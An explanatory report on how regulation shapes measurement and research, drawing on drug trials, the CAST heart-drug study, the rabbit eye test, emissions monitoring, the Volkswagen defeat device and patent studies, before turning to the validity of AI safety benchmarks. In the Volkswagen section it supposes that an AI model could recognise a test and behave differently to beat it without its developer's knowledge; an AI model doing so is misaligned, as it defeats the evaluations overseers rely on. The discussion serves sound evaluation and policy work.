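SUBSAFE's inspectors know what they need to prevent, but AI regulators often do not, because a capable model could fail in ways that nobody has seen. AI developers also lack the decades of test records needed to support a figure like the one-in-a-hundred valve failure in the example above. Davis-Besse's staff could have prevented the corrosion by acting on what the industry already knew. For AI, more of the necessary knowledge has yet to be discovered, so moving researchers onto compliance work could reduce safety more than it did in nuclear power.

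AI also has few past accidents to learn from, which makes near misses such as the recent hacking by AI agents more valuable. A body like INPO could collect and share reports of them. But American utilities mostly served separate territories when they founded INPO, while AI developers compete for the same customers and might not want rivals inspecting their work.

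## Histories of regulation that created new test methods

Navy inspectors can certify a submarine because engineers already know how to test its welds and valves. Where no reliable test exists, a legal demand for proof can push people to develop one. Regulators have made such demands in medicine, toxicology and pollution control for decades. In each field, the rules increased research on measurement, but some rules later kept a poor method in use.

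### Proof that drugs work

From 1938, American law required a drug's maker to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history by the agency historian Junod, quotes the FDA's former chief lawyer on the evidence companies sent in. A company doctor would give samples to local doctors and collect letters saying the patients had got along fine. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group, meaning comparable patients who do not get the new treatment and so show what would have happened without it.

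Congress changed drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. A company now needed the FDA's approval before it could sell a drug. It also had to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug was effective, from studies that were "adequate and well-controlled", a phrase the law did not define.

The definition came eight years later, out of a legal fight over old drugs. The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone, so the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, thirty panels of six experts assessed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, and found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

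When the FDA tried to withdraw the worst drugs, their makers went to court and blocked the first attempts. The agency faced a formal hearing on every drug. In 1970 it responded with a regulation defining a well-controlled study. Researchers had to compare the drug with a placebo, no treatment, another active treatment or records of earlier patients. A company could not get a hearing without positive results from at least two clinical studies. The courts accepted the regulation. By the end of 1971 the FDA had turned down dozens of requests for hearings and had found no company whose data justified one.

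The FDA eventually judged about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 ineffective, and the review removed more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations from sale. "Ineffective" meant that nobody had produced substantial evidence of a benefit, so a few of these drugs may have worked.

Trial methods also improved. FDA reviewers published hundreds of critiques of old studies, and in the late 1970s the agency worked with outside advisers and companies on nearly 30 guidelines for testing particular kinds of drug, such as those for ulcers or depression. Researchers founded an international Society for Clinical Trials in 1978. Germany later went through a similar sequence. Its 1976 medicines law made companies prove that their products worked. *60 years of Cimicifuga racemosa medicinal products*, a review of research on a herbal remedy, describes how German scientists argued for years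 over how to prove this. Many controlled trials followed in the 1980s.

Academic scientists had already worked out the controlled trial when the 1962 law gave companies a reason to pay for it. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill had published a randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948. He could justify leaving some patients without the drug because Britain could not afford enough for everyone. American funding for medical and scientific research also rose from $161 million in 1950 to more than $2.5 billion in 1968, which would have improved trials under any law. Junod writes that in the early 1960s government research institutes understood good trials better than the FDA did. Regulators have no equivalent method to adopt for the hardest questions about AI models.

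The rules also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without reducing the share that did not work, because the market already punished sellers of useless drugs. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy page, summarises his work and a 1981 study by Steven Wiggins that also found fewer new drugs. Peltzman's claim about the market is hard to reconcile with the FDA's finding that a third of the earlier drugs lacked evidence of any benefit. His claim that the law reduced the number of new drugs is more plausible, since trials are expensive. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, traces the idea of an "orphaned" drug to the years after the 1962 law, which required costly trials.

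FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on a hormone tablet in May 2026, sixty years after the review of old drugs began. A few cases remain open, and companies may keep selling the drugs in those cases until the agency decides.

### A heart-rhythm measure that misled doctors

A trial that counts deaths can take years and thousands of patients. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A surrogate becomes a regulated metric when a regulator accepts it as proof.

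In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had many extra heartbeats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. Many thought it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo, according to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). The government's heart institute still tested the drugs against a placebo, in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

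The investigators first gave the drugs to all 2,309 recruited patients. In 1,727 of them, one of three drugs suppressed the extra beats. The investigators then randomly assigned only those patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo, so a drug had already improved the accepted measure for everyone in the comparison.

The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). This is roughly one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped giving the two drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

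A likely explanation is that extra beats are mainly a sign of a damaged heart. A drug can stop the extra beats without repairing the damage, which is an example of causal Goodhart. The drug can also cause dangerous rhythms.

The FDA was only partly responsible. Maloney (1989) explains in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the agency had approved the drugs for life-threatening rhythms. It had also approved them for milder rhythms that caused symptoms, provided the doctor thought the benefit outweighed a known risk of making the rhythm worse. Doctors went further and prescribed them for benign extra beats, while advertisements in medical journals played down the danger. More than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs when the results came out. Once a regulator accepts a measure for one purpose, people can easily start using it for others for which nobody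 has checked it.

Other surrogates have proved reliable. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol, and many drugs that lower cholesterol prevent heart attacks and early deaths. Since 1992 the agency has had explicit authority to approve some drugs quickly based on a surrogate, and it usually requires the company to confirm the benefit afterward. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, a study of drugs approved in 2020, notes that the agency's standards of evidence have loosened over time.

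CAST could show that a measure was bad because deaths are easy to count and occurred within months. An AI regulator that accepts a model's refusal rate as evidence of safety has no comparable count to check it against. Few people attempt a biological attack, and nobody can tell how many gave up because a model refused to help.

### The rabbit eye test

In 1944 John Draize and two colleagues at the FDA published a method for scoring eye damage. A technician puts a small amount of a substance into one eye of a rabbit, leaves the other untreated and examines both over several days. The score runs from 0 to 110, with up to 80 points for damage to the cornea. The Draize test gave regulators a common scale, and it soon became the standard for cosmetics, cleaning products and pesticides.

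The scale was not very reliable. In 1971 Carrol Weil and Robert Scala reported that when about two dozen laboratories tested the same substances, some rated as severe irritants what others rated as mild or harmless. Weil and Scala advised against writing the test into any new regulation. Ten years later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose test guidelines many governments accept, adopted the test as an international guideline.

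Serious work on replacing animal tests began after a public campaign rather than a law. In 1980 the activist Henry Spira organised protests against the cosmetics company Revlon, which then gave $750,000 to Rockefeller University for research on alternatives. Governments later set up a European centre in 1991 and an American committee in 1997 to check whether new methods worked.

These bodies could compare a new test only with data from rabbits, which made their work difficult. Suppose the rabbit test classifies 85% of substances correctly and a new test is always right. The two will agree on only 85% of substances, so validators who insist on 90% agreement will reject a perfect test. A large European study published in 1995 compared nine alternatives on 60 chemicals and found none that could generally replace the rabbit test. Its organisers gave the variability of the rabbit data as one of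 the reasons.

The European Union then set deadlines for ending animal testing of cosmetics. It banned tests of finished products in 2004 and of ingredients in 2009, and from 2013 it banned the sale of cosmetics that companies had tested on animals anywhere to meet its rules. Companies that wanted to sell new ingredients in Europe needed other tests. In 2009 the OECD accepted two eye tests that use the eyes of slaughtered cows and chickens, and in 2015 it accepted one that uses human cells grown into tissue that resembles the eye's surface. In 2022 it approved fixed combinations of methods that can classify the eye hazard of many liquids without live animals.

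Even after the ban, scientists have no full substitute for animal tests of cancer risk or of harm to unborn children, and EU chemicals law can still require animal tests of a substance that cosmetics contain. Deadlines worked best for tests of eye and skin damage, where the harm is local and researchers could build a model of the tissue. This is some reason to doubt that a deadline alone would yield a test for hidden goals in an AI model.

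The United States has moved later and less firmly. A December 2022 law removed the requirement for animal tests from the drug statute but did not ban them. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal studies of drug safety the exception within three to five years, between 2028 and 2030, starting with antibody drugs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a goal in 2019 of ending its requests for tests on mammals by 2035, later dropped the date, and in 2025 said it would return to the goal. As of 2026, American companies may offer regulators evidence other than animal tests, but the phase-out is still mostly a plan.

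*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, an opinionated history, blames the 1938 and 1962 drug laws for locking in animal testing. It notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, so more testing on them would have missed the danger. Thalidomide does harm unborn rabbits, which weakens the example. But the wider point, that regulation can lock in a flawed method, fits the history of the eye test, which stayed standard for decades after scientists had documented its faults. The 1962 law may therefore have entrenched animal testing, a weaker method, as well as helping to spread the controlled trial.

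### Air monitors and smokestacks

Air pollution rules have handled changes of method better. When the EPA set national limits for common pollutants in 1971, it published a reference method for each, a detailed procedure for measuring the pollutant so that readings from different cities are comparable. Its method for nitrogen dioxide overstated low concentrations and understated high ones, so the agency withdrew it in 1973 and adopted a better one in 1976.

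The EPA also created a way to approve methods it had not thought of. A company with a new instrument runs it beside the reference method, and if the readings agree closely enough, the EPA designates the instrument as equivalent. States can then use it to show that they meet the limits. Instrument makers have a reason to invest in better sensors because they know how well a new one must perform to find a market.

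The acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990, went further by continuously measuring the pollution itself. Power plants had to hold one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and most had to install monitors in their smokestacks that took readings at least every 15 minutes. Testers periodically checked the monitors against a reference method.

A plant might have gained by letting its monitor fail when emissions were high. The rules therefore filled gaps in the data with estimates that became less favourable to the plant as its monitor's record got worse, which gave plants good reason to keep their monitors running. For example, if a plant emits 1 ton an hour, its monitor is out for 100 hours, and the rules assume 1.4 tons for each missing hour, the plant must give up 40 more allowances than it would have with a working monitor.

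Goodhart's law was less of a problem here than in CAST, because the regulated number was close to what Congress wanted to reduce. A plant could lower its reading only by emitting less or by tampering with a device that others would check. No AI developer has a comparable instrument for measuring the danger its models pose.

### Car tests and the road

European fuel tests for cars went wrong gradually. Since 2009 the EU has limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, which is almost the same as limiting their fuel use. For years inspectors measured these emissions by running cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a driving pattern that regulators had last amended in the 1990s.

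Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared official emissions figures with fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, published the report. Cars built in 2001 emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory, and those built in 2017 about 39% more. Average official emissions fell by 30% over the period, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, but estimated emissions on the road fell by only 10%.

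Carmakers had learned to do well on the test, and drivers had not changed enough to explain the growing gap between test and road results. Carmakers supplied the figures used to simulate air and tyre resistance on the rollers, and independent testers measured higher resistance. One study that Tietge and colleagues cite attributed more than a third of the gap to those figures, and another attributed more than half to tolerances in the laboratory procedure. The gap tended to jump when a company redesigned a model. A manufacturer that reported realistic values had to spend more to meet the same target, so the rule rewarded engineers for working on the test as well as on the car.

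The gap stopped growing after 2015, before the EU replaced the test. Manufacturers had already met that year's target and may also have run out of ways to exploit the old test. The new laboratory test, which the EU phased in from 2017, brought the official figures closer to reality. On-road testing began at about the same time, but it covers nitrogen oxides, not fuel use.

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) provides the best current data. It uses readings from about 8 million fuel meters, which new cars in the EU have had to carry since 2021.

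| New cars | Official test | Emissions on the road above the official figure |
|---|---|---|
| All types, 2001 | Old | 8% |
| All types, 2017 | Old | 39% |
| Petrol and diesel, including ordinary hybrids, 2021 | New | 18% |
| Petrol and diesel, including ordinary hybrids, 2023 | New | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2021 | New | 265% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2023 | New | 401% |

The early and late rows come from different kinds of data, so the fall from 39% to 18% is only a rough measure of the new test's effect. Records from a single German website allow a fairer comparison. For cars first registered in 2018, the gap was 30% against the old test's figures and about 8% against the new one's. By 2023, the gap against the new test's figures had risen to about 12%.

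Plug-in hybrids have such a large gap because the official figure depends on an assumption about how much people drive them on electricity. Suppose a hypothetical car emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes that 85% of driving is electric, the official figure is 22.5 grams. If only 25% is electric, the car emits 112.5 grams, five times as much. A manufacturer could benefit from this error without cheating on the test.

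Regulators can now use the meters to correct the assumption. The EU adjusted the formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) reports that a draft before the European Parliament would suspend later ones. Lawmakers may not use better measurements, particularly when they make an industry's targets harder to meet.

### How a university caught Volkswagen

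Volkswagen deliberately installed software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. According to the government's account, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software.

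The equipment that exposed Volkswagen owed much to an earlier case. In 1998 six makers of truck engines settled with the US government, which had accused them of programming engines to pollute more on the highway than in emissions tests. As part of the settlements, they paid for work at West Virginia University on a portable system that could measure a truck's emissions as it drove. In a dissertation from the same university, *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*, Kappanna (2015) links the settlements to later emissions standards for vehicles in use and to growing research on portable equipment.

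In 2012 the ICCT asked for road tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. It expected clean results that it could use to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that a university was awarded about $69,000 for the work. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) describe driving three diesel cars over varied routes with portable equipment on board. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit on most routes. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the truth to Californian regulators in September 2015, about sixteen months after the university finished its report.

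*Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) draws the lesson that anyone designing an AI evaluation should assume the other side is trying to beat it. An AI model that recognises a test might try to beat it without its developer's knowledge. Outsiders also have a harder job than the West Virginia team did, because anyone can rent a car and measure its exhaust on the road, but only the developer can see how a model behaves inside the company.

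### Conditions the successes share

These histories cannot show what scientists would have done without the rules. Controlled trials were already spreading before 1962, and electronics would have made pollution sensors cheaper anyway. The statisticians and engineers who improved official tests might otherwise have discovered something more valuable. Demands for proof that produced a method are also easier to remember than those that produced only paperwork. Still, four conditions recur where regulation appears to have improved measurement, and several of the failures lacked at least one of them.

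The burden of proof fell on the company, whereas before 1938 the government had to prove that the seller of a false remedy intended to defraud people. Junod describes the government's case against Banbar, a useless treatment for diabetes. The seller produced grateful letters from customers, and officials matched some of them with the same customers' death certificates. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale. A seller in that position didn't need to pay for a good clinical trial. The frontier AI laws put part of the burden on developers, who must assess their own models, but the American laws don't require developers to convince a regulator before a release.

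The FDA employed scientists who could judge the evidence. One of them, the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market because its maker had not supplied enough data on long-term toxicity. New York City's enforcement of its hiring law shows what happens when a regulator lacks such experts. At first the FDA kept its scientists away from the design of companies' trials because it feared they would lose their neutrality. It later decided that badly designed trials wasted everyone's time and became more involved. An AI regulator will also have to decide how involved its scientists should be in designing companies' tests.

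Someone also paid to find out whether the methods worked. The FDA paid for the academy's review, public money funded CAST and the European validation centre, and the truck-engine makers paid for portable sensors. Companies rarely have a reason to fund this work, because finding that the accepted test is poor can only hurt them. The audits that Illinois requires will not fill this gap, because auditors do not have to check whether a developer's tests can predict harm.

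Finally, the better systems had a legal route for replacing a method. Makers of air monitors could prove that a new instrument matched the reference method, and the OECD could add a guideline once validators approved it. The rules for car tests had no such route, so manufacturers' targets still depended on a 1990s driving pattern two decades later. Today's AI tests will probably become outdated much faster. Gal describes running a yearly competition for software that finds brain tumours in scans. Entrants looked for ways to raise their safety scores without building safer tools, and the organisers closed the loopholes by revising the metric for the following year. A regulator that has to amend a law or renegotiate a code to change a metric will usually be slower than the companies it is testing.

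## Patent and spending data on regulation and research

Economists have tried to estimate how regulation changes the amount of research companies do. They use patents, which record the type of invention and the application date, and companies' reported spending on research and development (R&D). Most of these studies concern pollution, because environmental rules have existed for decades and affect some industries much more than others.

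### The Porter hypothesis

In a 1991 essay in *Scientific American*, Michael Porter of Harvard Business School suggested that environmental rules can make a country's companies more competitive by stimulating innovation. One of his examples was DuPont, which developed a less harmful substitute when governments phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, distinguished three versions of this Porter hypothesis:

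- The weak form holds that rules stimulate some kinds of innovation, because companies look for cheaper ways to comply.
- The strong form holds that companies overlook profitable ideas until a rule forces them to think again, and that the resulting inventions earn them more than the rule costs.
- The narrow form holds that only certain rules stimulate innovation, namely those that set a result and leave the method to the company.

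The weak form is compatible with crowding out, because a company that was already spending its research budget well has to give up something more profitable to work on compliance.

Jaffe and Palmer followed 24 groups of American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. They used spending on pollution control equipment as a measure of how strict the rules were. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its later R&D spending was about 1.5% higher. The number of patents did not detectably change.

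Jaffe and Palmer compared each industry with itself over time and found a positive relationship between spending on pollution control and research. Industries that spent more on pollution control did less research than others, but this doesn't show that regulation suppresses research, because high-tech industries tend to pollute less whatever the rules. The relationship over time also varied by industry. R&D clearly rose with compliance spending in a third of the industries and clearly fell in one, fabricated metal products.

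An industry's total R&D spending can rise even as compliance work crowds out other research. Suppose its R&D rises from $100 million to $101.5 million after a new rule, and $4 million of the new total is spent on finding cheaper ways to comply. If the industry did no such research before, its spending on other research has fallen by $2.5 million. Jaffe and Palmer could not tell whether companies had diverted money in this way. They cite an international study by Lanjouw and Mody in which patents on environmental technology rose one or two years after compliance costs did. More environmental patents with no change in the total would be consistent with companies shifting effort from other inventions, but the two studies used different data, and a small rise in one category could easily be too small to detect in the total.

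The evidence favours the weak form. R&D spending and patent counts cannot confirm the strong form, because they do not show whether companies ended up better off. *The stringency of environmental regulation and the 'Porter Hypothesis'* gives a political reason to doubt the strong form. Companies and other interested groups bargain over a rule, and the final version usually requires no more than existing technology, or a predictable improvement on it, can achieve. Such a rule is unlikely to lead anyone to a profitable discovery. New York's RAISE Act went through similar bargaining.

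### Cheaper scrubbers and better scrubbers

The form of a rule can affect what engineers invent as well as how much. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 required most new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust, partly to protect the jobs of miners who dug high-sulphur coal. In 1990 Congress replaced this requirement with the system of tradable allowances that smokestack monitors made possible.

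Suppose a plant would emit 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without a scrubber. Under the 1977 rule, the owner gained nothing from removing 95% instead of 90%. Engineers had good reason to make scrubbers cheaper but no reason to make them remove more, and a better scrubber might even have led the regulator to tighten the standard. Under trading, removing the extra 500 tons left the owner with 500 more allowances to sell. These would have been worth $50,000 a year at $100 each, which is close to the low prices of the mid-1990s.

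Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, tested this reasoning on 180 scrubbers. The table covers the 147 that came under one of three federal laws.

| Law covering the plant | Scrubbers | Removed less than 90% | Removed exactly 90% | Removed more than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 act | 80 | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| 1977 amendments | 41 | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| 1990 amendments | 26 | 4% | 12% | 85% |

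(Nearly all the scrubbers below 90% under the 1977 amendments were legal, because plants with low emissions had to remove only 70%.)

Popp then estimated how much the patents of each period had improved the scrubbers that plants installed later. After four years, an average year's patents from 1979 to 1991 had raised the removal rate by 0.02 percentage points, while a year's patents from 1992 to 1997 had raised it by about 1.6 points. Patents from both periods lowered running costs. The average pre-1990 patent saved a plant about $4,000 a year, out of running costs of about $3 million. Popp estimated that the total savings across plants were worth several times the typical cost of the research behind a patent. The 1977 rule therefore led to useful research, but the benefit went to power companies and scrubber makers rather than to people breathing the air.

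This change would not have been visible from patent counts alone, because the number of scrubber patents fell slightly after 1990. One reason for the fall is that emissions trading let companies switch to low-sulphur coal, which had become cheaper to transport, instead of installing scrubbers. Switching fuels accounted for more than half of the emissions cuts in 1995. A flexible rule can reduce research simply because a known solution is cheaper.

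The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods without a control group of plants that stayed under the old rule. Only 26 scrubbers date from the trading period, and most of their owners chose to install them, whereas the 1977 amendments had forced other owners to. The 1990 law also gave some plants extra allowances for removing at least 90% of sulfur dioxide. Popp checked whether the older patents had taken longer to reach power plants and still found that they had almost no effect on removal. Results from later studies of other environmental rules differ on whether market-based rules lead to more green patents than direct requirements, so the result may not hold for every industry.

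An AI rule that accepts a fixed score on a fixed test resembles the 90% requirement. Developers would have reason to look for cheaper ways to reach the score, and the number of safety papers might rise as they did. But AI regulators cannot copy the 1990 solution, because they have no equivalent of the smokestack monitor.

### Companies on either side of a threshold

Some rules apply only above a certain size, which gives researchers a better comparison group. The EU carbon market requires operators of power stations and factories to hold allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit, but only at sites that are large enough. Of two similar companies, one may be covered only because it owns a slightly larger boiler. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) used these size criteria to estimate the market's effect on patents. They found that covered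 companies increased their low-carbon patenting by as much as 10%. They saw no sign that these companies' other patenting fell, or that patenting changed at companies outside the market.

This is the best evidence here against crowding out, though a small loss would be hard to detect. If a company files 100 patents a year and 3 are low-carbon, a 10% rise in low-carbon patents adds 0.3 of a patent. If that displaced an equal amount of other work, the other 97 would fall by only 0.3%, far less than the normal variation from year to year.

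In France, by contrast, regulation discouraged patenting among companies just below a size threshold. A company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied about 182,000 companies from 1994 to 2007. Larger companies were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share holding one dipped just below 50 employees.

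Companies of that size might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the law, so Aghion and colleagues looked at what exporters did when foreign demand for their products grew. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. The increase was much smaller at companies with 45 to 49 employees, presumably because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

Aghion and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. The 5.7% figure depends heavily on how strongly the rules discourage large companies, which is hard to measure. When they varied the strength of this effect, the middle half of the results ranged from about 1% to 10.5%.

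Aghion and colleagues found the loss only in incremental inventions, which they identified by how often later patents cited an invention or how new its description was. A company that expects to cross the threshold has reason to aim for a success large enough to repay the extra cost. Regulation may not always spare the most ambitious research, however. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of multinational companies in which stricter employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

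The French rules made companies reluctant to grow, which is different from moving researchers onto compliance work. The nearest AI equivalent would be a developer that deliberately stays below the revenue or computing thresholds in the American state laws. The leading developers are already far above the revenue threshold, so this effect could matter more for the companies trying to catch up with them.

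### What the new research replaces

*Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (Popp and Newell, working paper 2009, journal version 2012) examines whether one kind of research displaces another. When American companies spent more on energy research, industries that did little of it did not cut their own R&D, so the money was not coming from unrelated industries. The figures for industries that did a lot of energy research were too imprecise to show whether it had displaced their other research.

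Popp and Newell then examined patents that individual companies applied for between 1970 and 1999. At 31 companies with patents in alternative energy, each additional energy patent came with roughly one fewer patent of other kinds, which would mean complete crowding out. But the estimate was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. They found no crowding out at 13 companies working on cleaner cars. These companies were larger, so they may have had enough money to do both kinds of research, but the sample was too small to be sure.

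The displaced research may not have been a loss to the environment. At 12 oil refiners, the share of patents on alternative energy tended to rise when the share on refining fell (a correlation of −0.70). Some of this correlation is automatic, because the shares must add up to 100%. Still, a policy meant to reduce fossil fuel use might well aim to displace research on oil refining.

The same question matters for AI. A new testing duty crowds out substantive safety research if it takes people away from studying hidden goals, but not if it takes the same number of engineers away from making models more capable. Total research spending would look the same in both cases.

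The most direct evidence of displacement comes from Austria, which set limits on volatile organic compounds, the vapours that products such as paints and solvents give off. In a survey that Popp and Newell cite, most companies had cancelled or postponed other R&D projects to work on meeting the limits. The share of their R&D budgets that companies spent on compliant products ranged from almost nothing to nearly all. The work also gave companies useful ideas they had not expected. The survey cannot show how much research the companies lost permanently, because managers may blame a rule for projects they would have dropped anyway, and postponed projects may still go ahead.

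### Why the results carry over only partly

Patents record inventions that someone expects to sell, use or keep from competitors, such as a cheaper pollution scrubber. A demonstration that a popular method for detecting deception in AI models does not work may be more valuable to safety than a patentable invention, but nobody can sell it. Patent studies therefore mainly measure research that companies already had a commercial reason to do. Research without a market may be easier to displace, because a manager who cuts it loses no revenue.

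The pollution studies also group together all research unrelated to the rule. None of them measured whether scrubber rules drew engineers away from work on another pollutant that no law yet covered, which would be a closer parallel to the worry about AI.

Another difference is that AI safety research may be limited more by the supply of researchers than by money. Jaffe and Palmer note that this supply can hardly grow in the short run, so extra research in a regulated industry may mean less elsewhere. Suppose 200 specialists in AI safety earn $1 million a year each, and a new law makes companies compete for them until pay rises by 15%. Recorded spending rises from $200 million to $230 million, which would look like crowding in. But research would have fallen, because the same 200 people are doing the work and some of them have moved to writing reports.

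Climate economists have had to choose between similar assumptions. According to Popp and Newell, climate policy gains little from the research it prompts in a model that fixes the supply of researchers, because each new energy project displaces another project. The gains are larger in a model where energy research and other research support each other. The disagreement over k and the fixed budget in the multitask model is the same, and better data on pollution will not resolve it for AI.

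### What an equivalent AI study would need

A study of AI developers would have to measure researchers' time, since spending figures can mislead and most of the work is not patented. Companies could supply quarterly records of the hours and computing power used on each project. People who did not know which projects the law affected would then classify each one as compliance work, substantive safety research, both, or capabilities work. The study would also have to follow outside testing firms and universities, because specialists who leave a company may continue their research elsewhere.

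Finding a comparison group would be harder. Although the European and American laws take effect at different times, the same few companies sell in all these places, so no leading developer remains unregulated. Developers just under the $500 million threshold are smaller and may differ in other ways. Researchers could instead compare research topics within a company, such as biological weapons, which the laws name, and the welfare of AI models, which they do not. But if managers move people from one topic to the other, both change at once and the comparison exaggerates the law's effect.

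The small number of companies is also a problem. Suppose researchers compared six covered developers with six similar ones outside the law, and research hours at each typically rose or fell by about 20% a year for unrelated reasons. The comparison would usually miss any effect smaller than about a third, so it would not detect one like the carbon market's, which was up to 10%. Weekly records around release dates would provide many more observations and could show whether researchers return to their projects after a deadline, but they would not capture projects that managers never approved.

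The study also needs records from before the rule. It is already late to start collecting them for the European duties and California's law. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, so developers that start keeping records now could still provide a year of data from before the first audit, although they may begin preparing for it well before then.

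## Tests of whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety

Safety benchmarks are easier to study than the working hours of safety researchers, because many of the tests and models are public. Anyone can run models through a test and see what the scores correlate with. If a law accepts those scores as evidence of safety, it matters whether they actually measure it.

### Construct validity

Psychologists had this problem long before AI researchers did. They can't measure anxiety directly, so they ask questions, add up the answers and then have to show that the total reflects anxiety and not, say, reading ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to measure.

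Take the invented test from the discussion of Goodhart's law, in which a regulator sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and counts refusals. Several kinds of evidence could support the claim that the count measures safety:

- Content validity: the requests cover all the important dangers, not only chemistry.
- Ecological validity: they resemble what people with bad intentions actually send.
- Predictive validity: models that refuse more go on to cause fewer incidents.
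- Convergent validity: other tests of the same property rank the models in a similar order.
- Discriminant validity: tests of something different, such as mathematics, rank them in a different order.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the last two to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. These two are the easiest kinds of validity to check for AI because checking them takes only scores. Checking predictive validity takes a record of incidents, and serious incidents are rare.

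Benchmark designers often don't check whether their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, drawn from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested; the paper's example is "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

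Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Suppose one model refuses 95% of 200 dangerous requests and another refuses 93%. Chance alone would often produce a gap of that size, so a rule with a pass mark of 94% would pass one model and fail the other even though they may be equally safe.

Bean and colleagues covered benchmarks of every kind, and only 8.1% concerned alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend. Their percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two reviewers who read the same article was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

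### The Safetywashing study

The best-known test of discriminant validity for safety benchmarks came from a team led by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks rank models differently from ordinary tests of ability. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They rescaled each test so that its average was 0 and its variance was 1.
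2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the twelve scores that spreads the models out most. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between models, and they called it the capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score meant safer. They then calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two orders are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

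For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
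| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists attack text found by automated search | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
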